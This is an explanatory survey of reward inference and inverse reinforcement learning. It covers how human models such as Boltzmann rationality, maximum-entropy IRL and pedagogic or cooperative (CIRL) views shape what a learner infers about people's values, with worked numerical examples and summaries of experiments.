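# Learning human values through a model of how people give feedback

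## Why inferring values requires a model of the person

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does or says. Engineers use it because a machine that learns by trial and error needs a numerical score to maximize, and for complicated tasks it is very hard to write a score that never rewards the wrong thing. People give plenty of evidence of what they want when they drive, pick one photograph over another, push a robot arm aside, or give orders. The oldest branch of reward inference, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses observed actions, usually demonstrations. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) first formalized it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

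Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires some idea of how wants lead to behaviour. The human model is that idea written as a rule, and researchers disagree about what the rule should be.

### Rewards, policies and decision processes

IRL uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of a car, the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the car's physics.

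A reward function R attaches a number to states and actions, and stands for what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected value of this sum. Q\*(s, a) is the expected sum for someone who takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

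Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function R. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers R from a policy or a sample of actions. Ng and Russell made the simplest assumption about the person, that the observed policy is optimal. They meant IRL to be used for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

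Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem as one of weighing evidence. Their learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its total over all reward functions turns it into probabilities. P(R) is the prior. The middle term, the likelihood, is the human model. It gives the probability that a person with reward function R would behave as this person did. Nobody can compute it from the behaviour alone or from the environment, because it is a claim about how people behave.

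Ramachandran and Amir modelled the person using two assumptions. The person is trying to maximise total reward rather than, say, trying things out to see what happens, and the person's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. For each action they used a Boltzmann rule, under which better actions are exponentially more probable, with a parameter for how far to trust the person's ability to choose well.

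Both assumptions can fail in ordinary life. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still discovering which films they like. The paper proves that what an observer can recover depends on how such a user learns. If the observer assumes only that the user's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero, the observer can learn to predict the best action, but no algorithm can guarantee recovery of the reward values. If the user instead follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that converge on the truth, the observer can recover the values by counting past actions, up to a constant that the observer has to fix in advance.

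The prior also affects what the learner infers. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the learner has no initial information about the rewards, or one concentrated near zero when most states are probably irrelevant. Enough informative data usually corrects for a poor prior, but not for a poor likelihood, because the learner uses that likelihood to interpret every observation.

Much practical work drops the prior altogether and looks for the single reward function that makes the observed actions most probable:

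R̂ = the R that maximises Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of state and action. This is maximum likelihood. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use it because it copes better than the full Bayesian calculation with large environments. The human model now carries the whole inference, together with whatever limits the designer has put on the form of R.

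### One cup of tea, three conclusions

Suppose a person is offered tea and coffee and takes tea. The learner has two hypotheses, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", and gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

Say the learner takes the person to be reliable, someone who picks the preferred drink 95% of the time. A tea-lover would then take tea with probability 0.95 and a coffee-lover with probability 0.05, so

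P(prefers tea | took tea) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

If the learner instead assumes that the person chooses almost at random, picking the preferred drink 52% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.52 probability that the person prefers tea. The learner has then learned almost nothing from seeing them choose it. If the learner assumes that the person is contrary and picks the preferred drink only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 0.05, which means a 95% probability that the person prefers coffee.

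| Assumed person | Chance of picking the preferred drink | P(prefers tea) after one tea | P(prefers tea) after ten teas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.95 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Nearly random | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Contrary | 0.05 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

Maximum likelihood returns "prefers tea" for the first two rows and "prefers coffee" for the last. It gives the same answer for the reliable person and the nearly random one, without indicating how weak the evidence is in the second case.

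The right-hand column is the worrying one. Ten cups do nothing to settle the disagreement between the reliable and the contrary reading; they make each learner surer of its own answer. Nor can the learner check which reading fits better. A reliable tea-lover and a contrary coffee-lover both take tea 95% of the time, so they leave identical records. A learner that starts with even odds on "reliable" and "contrary" will sit at 0.5 for ever, however many cups it watches. (An impossibility theorem, which comes up later, makes a much more general version of this point.)

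People rarely choose the hot drink they like less, but they do act against their preferences in similar ways. For example, someone might keep eating crisps while wishing to stop. A learner that assumes people reliably choose what they prefer will infer that this person likes crisps and doesn't want to stop.

### What each kind of feedback asks of the model

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit one template, in which the person picks an option from a set and is more likely to pick a better one. Besides the person's reliability, a designer has to specify the choice set, meaning the options the system believes the person was choosing among, and what the paper calls a grounding, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because the reward function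 scores behaviour and cannot directly score feedback such as a shove or a sentence.

- **Comparisons** ask the least. The person sees two trajectories (complete runs of the task) and picks one. The choice set is on the screen and needs no translation, so the model has only to say how reliably people pick the better run.
- **Demonstrations** bring in a choice set that nobody displays: every trajectory the person could have produced. The model has to get that set right and assume that the person searched it well. In return they carry more information. In the paper's small grid world with a rug, a comparison of two paths that both reach the goal shows that walking on the rug is bad but says nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows that the goal is good as well, because the paths not taken include some that never get there.
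- **Corrections**, such as pushing a robot arm in mid-movement, need a set of pushes the person might have given. They also need a rule for how a push at one instant should alter the rest of the movement. Jeon and colleagues bend the whole path smoothly towards the new point.
- **Instructions** need a set of sentences the person might have said and an account of which behaviours fit each one. "Do not go into the water" fits a robot that never moves. A listener rejects that reading because a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so, and this takes a model of how speakers choose their words.

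Even feedback that looks like a plain reward needs interpreting. Experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people reward or punish a robot based on how its behavior compares with what they expected. A learner that treats each "+1" as a direct measurement of the reward function therefore has the wrong model of the person.

A system can combine sources of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods if the observations are independent given the reward. If it assumes the wrong choice set for one source, that error affects the combined result. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a bad enough model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

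### A wrong model and too little information

Reward inference can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use notation that distinguishes them. Let R\* be the person's true reward function and g the true rule by which rewards produce behaviour, so that the learner observes g(R\*). The learner has its own model of the person, f. Given unlimited data, it settles on some reward function R for which f(R) = g(R\*), so R would explain the behaviour if f were true.

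Misspecification means that the model of the person is wrong, so f differs from g. The learner that assumes the person is reliable while watching a contrary one is misspecified, and it becomes nearly certain of something false.

Even when the model of the person is correct, their reward function may not be identifiable. If several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour under that model, no amount of that behaviour will tell them apart. For example, a person who never errs will pick tea over coffee whether tea is worth one point more or ten, so the choices reveal the order of preference but not the size of the gap. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which one policy makes sense under three quite different rewards. The policy keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states, and any of the three might be the rewarded one. Ng and Russell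 called this degeneracy, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a system that only needs a good policy can ignore the difference. When the ambiguity does matter, resolving it requires a different kind of data. Cao and colleagues show that, for one family of noisy policies, observing behaviour under the same reward but two different discount factors can resolve it. But if the learner's model of the person is wrong, more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

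Researchers differ on whether misspecification and identifiability can be studied separately. Hong and colleagues call identifiability "orthogonal" to their question and assume that the data single out one reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and they analyse both problems together. The tea example supports Skalse and Abate, at least in practice, because widening the human model to allow for contrary people guards against misspecification but also leaves the learner stuck at 0.5.

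### Why not copy the person instead?

A designer could avoid much of this by training a machine to do what people do. This approach, called imitation learning, does not require a theory of what people want.

The usual argument for inferring a reward function is that a machine can use it to work out a new policy when the environment changes. A policy copied from people covers only the situations in which they were observed. Ramachandran and Amir therefore call the reward the most "transferable" description of a task. Steinhardt and Evans compare people driving in the 1930s with a self-driving car in 2016. The task is nominally the same, but the drivers' movements are of little use to the car.

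The other argument is that a machine that copies a person also copies their mistakes, while one that has learned the person's goal may do better than the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Syed and Schapire (2007) with showing that a learned policy can sometimes outperform the human's.

To learn a skill, though, an algorithm doesn't need to infer the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. Finding out what a person values is harder, and a wrong reward counts as a failure there even if it happens to produce good driving.

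A recent experiment compared the two approaches in a language model. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a small model to copy 4,000 demonstration answers. After copying alone, the model's answers beat the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. They then inferred a reward from the same demonstrations by fitting a classifier to distinguish them from the model's own answers, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. Training the copy further on that reward raised the win rate to 85.8%. Training on the inferred reward without the copying stage gave only 72.1%, so in this experiment the reward worked as a supplement to imitation. Because another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations and a third judged the answers, the result provides evidence about how much a learner can extract from demonstrations,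 but hardly any about human values.

The main reason to infer rewards is to transfer them to new environments, but this is also where the guarantees are weakest. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard human models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as the machine stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but they cannot guarantee this in a new one. Hong and colleagues add that some environments magnify even a small difference between the learned reward and the true one.

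### Four views of the person

Researchers have given four main answers to the question of what the human model should be. The most common treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is better for them and err less when more is at stake. The second treats them as teachers and speakers, who pick their demonstrations and words partly so that the learner will understand. The third builds in particular biases that psychologists have documented, such as impatience. The fourth, more sceptical answer is that nobody can infer values from behaviour without adding assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply. Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to assume that a person is teaching or that they are not, in which direction a wrong model skews the inferred values, whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values, and whether a system could ever notice that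 its model of the person is mistaken.

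## The view that people are noisily rational

Boltzmann rationality is the standard formula for noisy rationality. It gives the probability that a person picks option c from a choice set C as

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best one.

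Suppose tea has a reward of 1 and coffee a reward of 0. At β = 1, the probability that a person chooses tea is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. At β = 0.5 it is 62%, and at β = 5 it is 99.3%. With two options and a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so the same calculation works for smaller and larger gaps.

| β | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
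| 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The 73% appears twice because β and the reward only appear multiplied together. A careful person with a mild preference can behave identically to a careless person with a strong one, so a value of β can't be interpreted until the designer fixes a scale for the rewards.

For a sequence of actions, the formula replaces the immediate reward with Q\*, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. At each step, the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q\*(s, a)). Suppose a walker can turn left for a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or right for nothing now and 4 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q\* is 1 for left and 3.6 for right, so at β = 1 the walker turns right 93% of the time. Some researchers instead use a "soft" Q, which accounts for the person also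 choosing noisily at later steps.

### Luce's choice rule

In psychology, the formula goes back to a rule that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce gave each option a positive strength v and made the probability of choosing option a equal to v(a) / Σ v(b), its share of the total strength of all the options. Setting v equal to exp(β × reward) gives the Boltzmann formula.

Luce derived the rule from an axiom implying that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. Under the axiom, if someone chooses tea twice as often as coffee, they may choose both less often once juice is added, but they will still choose tea twice as often as coffee. This is hard to test fully because, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out, Luce's original result requires data on every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys can't collect.

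Luce's axiom has a well-known problem. Suppose a person chooses tea half the time and coffee half the time, and the café starts offering the same coffee in a red cup as well. Luce's rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of choosing tea falls from a half to a third just because the coffee comes in a second cup colour.

More recently, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point. In *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice*, they ask which rules give the same predictions about a decision whether or not the analyst also models an unrelated one. They prove that only "mixed-logit" rules, which are Boltzmann rules or averages of them, have this property.

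### The least committed distribution

The second source is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tried to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they took. Their derivation starts from averages and ends with the exponential formula.

They first describe each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these, θ·f(ζ). The learner tries to estimate the weights θ.

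Next they average the features over the observed trips and require the model to reproduce that average:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = observed average

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner whose average features match the expert's earns as much reward on average as the expert, if the reward is a weighted sum of those features. But many distributions over routes can match the same averages. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two turns, and a driver averages half a turn per trip. The driver might split trips equally between the first two routes, or take the route with no turns three-quarters of the time and the route with two turns the rest of the time.

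To choose among these, Ziebart and colleagues take the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the winner has no preference among routes beyond what the averages require. Maximising it under the constraint, with one Lagrange multiplier for each feature, gives log P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + constant, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

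where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. In the three-route example the probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, and the inferred reward of a turn is −0.83. β doesn't appear because the size of θ does its job.

Fitting θ is then simple. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature average minus the average the model currently predicts, so the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the drivers show more of than predicted. If each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no false peaks where the algorithm can get stuck. Random outcomes require an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

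Jeon and colleagues adapt the argument to a person who settles for "good enough", an idea they take from Herbert Simon. If we know only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the maximum-entropy distribution is again Boltzmann, with a β that falls as ε rises. In the tea example, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.007 to β = 5. A β of −∞ describes a person who always picks the worst option, like the contrary coffee-lover of the previous section, but researchers normally allow only positive values.

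Both derivations show that the formula is a sensible choice for someone who knows only an average, but whether people's mistakes follow this pattern has to be tested with data.

### Routes or turns?

Ziebart and colleagues applied the formula to whole routes, while Ramachandran and Amir had applied it to single actions through Q\*. The two models can give different probabilities. In an example from the 2008 paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a defect, since under the action model the best policy may not be the most probable one. The red cup example gives the action model some support,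 though, because a driver might well treat the two routes that share a road as one option if they are nearly the same.

The whole-route model predicted drivers' routes slightly better than the action model in their tests. They recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, using a map with over 300,000 road segments. They then tested the models on 7,403 trips held back from training. The whole-route model's predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. It got at least 90% of the route right on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the action model and 43.1% for the fastest route.

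In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) model demonstrations one action at a time, because when outcomes are uncertain, a person can't control what happens next and so can't select a whole trajectory in advance.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues call their template for feedback "reward-rational choice". With ψ for the grounding, it applies the Boltzmann formula to the behaviour that each option stands for:

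P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

If an option corresponds to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

For a demonstration, ψ leaves the trajectory unchanged, and the learner compares its reward with the rewards of all the other possible trajectories. A comparison uses the same ψ but has only two options, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on people's preferences.

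An emergency stop needs more translation, because the person either presses the button or does nothing. Jeon and colleagues translate pressing the button into the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing into the path the robot was going to take.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a rug. Standing still is worth 0, and the robot thinks crossing the rug is equally likely to be worth −4 or +1. At β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.98 if crossing is worth −4 and 0.27 if it is worth +1. After a press, the robot's probability that the rug is off limits rises from 50% to 78%. If nobody presses, it drops to 2%. Under this model, then, silence is strong evidence that the robot may cross, which is a reasonable inference if the person is watching but badly wrong if they have left the room.

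Researchers can define the choice set in different ways within this formalism, even for a single button. Ghosal and colleagues let the person choose any stopping time along the robot's planned path, whereas Jeon and colleagues offer only stop or continue.

Jeon and colleagues also fit into the template some evidence that isn't feedback in the ordinary sense. An untrodden carpet beside a well-used path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. When an engineer writes a reward function, the robot treats it as one option among those the engineer could have written, and uses it as evidence about what the engineer wanted instead of obeying it to the letter. A person's decision to hit the off switch when they could have gently corrected the robot also gives it information about what they want.

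### What happens when β is wrong

Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters. Their simulated people gave feedback on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, with a reward function that assigns a value to each of four colours. Each learner received five pieces of feedback and weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions. One learner assumed β = 1, another first estimated β from a calibration round in which the person pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each, and a third was given the true β. The score was regret, which is 0 if a robot pursuing the inferred reward does as well as one pursuing the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

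The learner with an estimated β did about as well as the one given the true value, and its average error in β was only about 0.05 for each kind of feedback. The learner with β fixed at 1 did clearly worse when people were noisier than that, but its regret was hardly higher when they were more reliable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

If a person picks an option that is one point worse than the best, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward function. This is 0.37 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10. A learner that assumes a high β will therefore reject the true reward function after one or two mistakes. Choosing the best option doesn't cause this problem at any β, because the true reward function always gives that option at least an equal share of the probability.

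Ghosal and colleagues also make the stronger claim that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the formula, and the claim fails in general when the denominator is included. If the person chooses tea, a reward function that puts tea three points ahead gives that choice a higher probability than one that puts it one point ahead, even if the true difference is one point. The advice to guess low doesn't depend on this claim. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when β was too low, the inferred reward values were further from the true ones, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. That inaccuracy is acceptable for a robot crossing a grid, but it is more of a problem when the aim is to learn how much a person values something.

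They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key in time. Estimating β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The sample is small, and the calibration depends on telling people what to want, which nobody can do with the values people already hold.

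### Which feedback to ask for

A learner that picks its own questions uses β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues studied the two uses separately. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and using the correct β mattered more for choosing the question. In another, the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. It still correctly asked for demonstrations most of the time but trusted them far too much, so using the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answer.

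A demonstration can give the learner more information than a comparison because the person chooses from every possible path, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it does so only when the person is reliable. A noisy demonstrator often takes one of the many paths that reveal little about the reward. A comparison can leave those paths out and offer two whose difference is informative. In a small worked case, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons once β rose above about 1.

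The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on the amount of data. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for people who never err, the limit of infinite β. With five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. With unlimited queries, comparisons ruled out the most, because a person can compare any two paths, even ones that start in different places, while a demonstration only shows that one path beats the others from the same start. These results agree with Ghosal and colleagues at high β, but they don't support starting with demonstrations when the person is bad at giving them.

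### The formula in current work

Researchers still build on this model when they combine kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) specifies choice sets and groundings for six kinds, including ratings and descriptions of which features are good. Larian and colleagues use the same formula to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, then choose the environments and questions that rule out the most reward functions. On ten grid worlds not used in training, the resulting rewards produced zero regret with each kind of feedback, while questions chosen at random across the training environments left substantial regret.

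Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train one neural network to infer a reward from four kinds of feedback at once. They model demonstrations and comparisons with the Boltzmann formula, ratings with cut-off points between the grades, and stops with a chance of intervention that grows as the robot's mistakes accumulate. In a grid world with a cliff, the rewards learned from a single kind of feedback scored between 41 and 84, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal. All four together scored 100. Part of that gain came from more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, the four-way combination scored 62, about the same as ratings alone, although demonstrations and ratings together reached 99.

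They also tested a learner that overestimates β. When demonstrations were generated at β = 0.1 and the learner assumed β = 10, the score from demonstrations alone fell from 80 to 15. Adding the other three kinds of feedback, all modelled correctly, raised it only to 38. The same sort of error about comparisons lowered the score with all four kinds of feedback only from 100 to 90. A designer who combines sources can't count on the correctly modelled ones to make up for a bad model of demonstrations.

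All the feedback in these two studies is simulated, and Baur and colleagues generate their demonstrations and comparisons from the Boltzmann formula itself. Their experiments show how well the inference works if people behave this way, and how badly it can fail if β is wrong, but they can't show that people do behave this way.

### Why it remains the default, and what it leaves out

The best argument for Boltzmann rationality is that it allows for mistakes. If we instead assume that people never err, a single mistake gives the true reward function a probability of zero, and real demonstrations may fit no useful reward function at all. Ziebart and colleagues raise this second problem against an earlier method, which looked for a reward function that made the expert's behaviour clearly better than any alternative. The Boltzmann formula gives every choice some probability, so occasional random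 slips average out as data accumulate.

The noisily rational model is also easy to work with. Its likelihood is smooth, which suits the gradient methods that train neural networks, and evidence from different sources can be combined by multiplying the likelihoods. A single number represents the person's competence, and Ghosal and colleagues could estimate it from 20 pieces of feedback. A richer model of human error would need more data to fit and would rest on more assumptions that could be wrong.

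The main objection to the formula is that it treats errors as random, but people also err systematically. Suppose a man would prefer, on reflection, to be asleep by eleven, but stays up on 73% of nights because the next morning seems far away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that he prefers staying up, by 2 points if β = 0.5, 1 point if β = 1 and 0.2 points if β = 5. Changing β changes the size of the inferred preference, but no positive value reverses it.

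Defenders can reply that a well-chosen β still limits the damage, since a learner that assumes a lot of noise infers less from each choice. Ghosal and colleagues have some evidence for this. They simulated people who gave too little weight to the future and too much to the most intense moments. Assuming β = 1 led to a regret of 0.37, estimating β reduced it to 0.11, and a learner with the correct model of both biases reached 0.05. But estimating β did not help when the simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When they were extremely short-sighted, the formula could reproduce their behaviour almost perfectly, but the learner still did worse than one that modelled the bias, because nearly all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, especially where safety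 is at stake.

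## The view that people act as teachers and speakers

The previous section used the Boltzmann formula to describe someone who pursues a reward as if nobody were learning from them. But people often know that somebody is learning from them, and they act differently as a result. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes goes slowly, exaggerates the loops and repeats the hard part, even though none of this ties the shoes sooner. The second view of the human model takes this teaching into account, and a learner that expects people to teach can infer more from the same behaviour.

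A literal human simply pursues the reward, and a literal learner assumes that people do this. A pedagogic human acts to teach the reward, and a pragmatic learner assumes that people are teaching.

### A walk across the grass

An example adapted from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows where the extra information comes from. A woman walks to a goal while a learner, who already knows that people may walk on the pavement, watches to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. One route crosses the grass and the other keeps to the pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, and a literal human takes each half the time. If it is not allowed, she always takes the pavement.

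The literal learner starts with even odds. If it sees her on the grass, it knows that grass is fine. If it sees her on the pavement, Bayes' rule gives

P(off limits | pavement) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

Now suppose she thinks about what this learner will conclude. If grass is fine, walking on it would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and taking the pavement would leave that belief at 1/3. If she picks each route in proportion to those beliefs, she takes the grass with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If grass is off limits, she still keeps to the pavement. A pragmatic learner that expects all this treats the pavement as stronger evidence:

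P(off limits | pavement) = 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5

The reasoning can continue, with the woman teaching the pragmatic learner and a more sophisticated learner expecting that.

| Rounds of teaching | Chance she takes the grass if it is fine | P(off limits) after seeing the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

In the limit, she always crosses the grass when she is allowed to, so the learner can answer the question from a single walk. Milli and Dragan's own version reaches this limit in one step because their teacher always picks the more informative route.

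A literal learner watching a literal human gives the truth a probability of 2/3, averaged over the two possibilities. This rises to 3/4 if the human starts teaching and the learner stays literal, and to 4/5 if the learner also becomes pragmatic. Most of the gain therefore comes from the human's teaching.

### Showing and doing

The calculation matters only if people really do change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this by asking some people to do a task and others to show it. Their model of the teacher is the grass calculation with one extra parameter:

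P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

The right-hand side is the belief a literal observer would form after the demonstration. At α = 1 this is the rule from the grass example, and as α grows the teacher becomes more likely to choose the most informative demonstration. The paper illustrates this with the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws, but anyone shown the first would conclude the concept was "the number 2".

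In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those told to show a partner the reward's location chose routes that ruled out the other goals on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just collecting the reward.

In the second experiment, 58 people each crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone read which colours were safe. The "doing" group then played only for points. The "showing" group also played for points, but was instructed to show a partner which colours were safe. The partner would watch the demonstration and then play on a different grid, earning points that would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

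The doing group took efficient routes. People in the showing group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth over the border between two safe colours. On average they revisited 1.38 tiles per round, compared with 0.10 in the doing group. They earned about as many points for themselves as the doing group. When Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal human, it recovered the reward function more accurately from showing than from doing.

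The 2016 model chooses a whole demonstration at once, from a list of fairly short ones. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a teacher who plans step by step and receives, at each step,

ordinary reward + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

The parameter κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. This model explains the pacing, because each extra crossing of a safe tile gives the observer a little more evidence.

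The 2018 paper also tested human learners. New participants each watched one of the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Half of them read that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for demonstrations from the showing group. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied the odds by only 1.14. For someone who would otherwise get 80% of answers right, the first effect would raise the score to about 86% and the second to about 82%. As in the grass example, the teacher's behaviour mattered more than the learner's expectations. The experiment also found no sign that the second effect depended on whether the demonstrator really was teaching, which is surprising if the effect comes from participants interpreting the demonstrator more accurately.

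*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people told to show something plan for an observer's beliefs or simply move more erratically. It fitted two models to each person's moves, one that only pursues reward with some noise and one that also plans for the observer's beliefs. The second model fitted the showing group far better (p < 10⁻³⁹), which rules out noise alone as the explanation. For the doing group, it was no significant improvement (p = 0.15).

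These experiments are good evidence that people can teach through their actions without training. But teaching was easy in them because participants were asked to teach, were rewarded for it with a bonus, and lost no points for pacing over safe tiles. Their partner was also supposed to be another person. The experiments don't show that someone will teach a machine unprompted, and it would be a mistake to assume that a driver on the way to work will do so.

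### A game with a shared reward

The experiments asked people to teach, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why someone who only wants a good result might teach without being asked. It starts from two problems with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful robot. First, if a robot infers from someone's mornings that they want coffee and adopts that reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself. Second, someone making coffee as efficiently as possible is not giving a good lesson in how to make it, because a good teacher would also show where the spare beans are and what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

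Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. At each turn, both see the state s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both actions affect the next state, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ describes what the human wants. She knows it from the start, while the robot has only a prior over it and must learn more from her actions. Teaching and learning earn reward only indirectly, because a robot that knows θ earns more for both players.

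Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to prove that the human does not always do best by acting like an expert, even when the robot expects one. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot treats all values of θ as equally likely before it sees the human's move.

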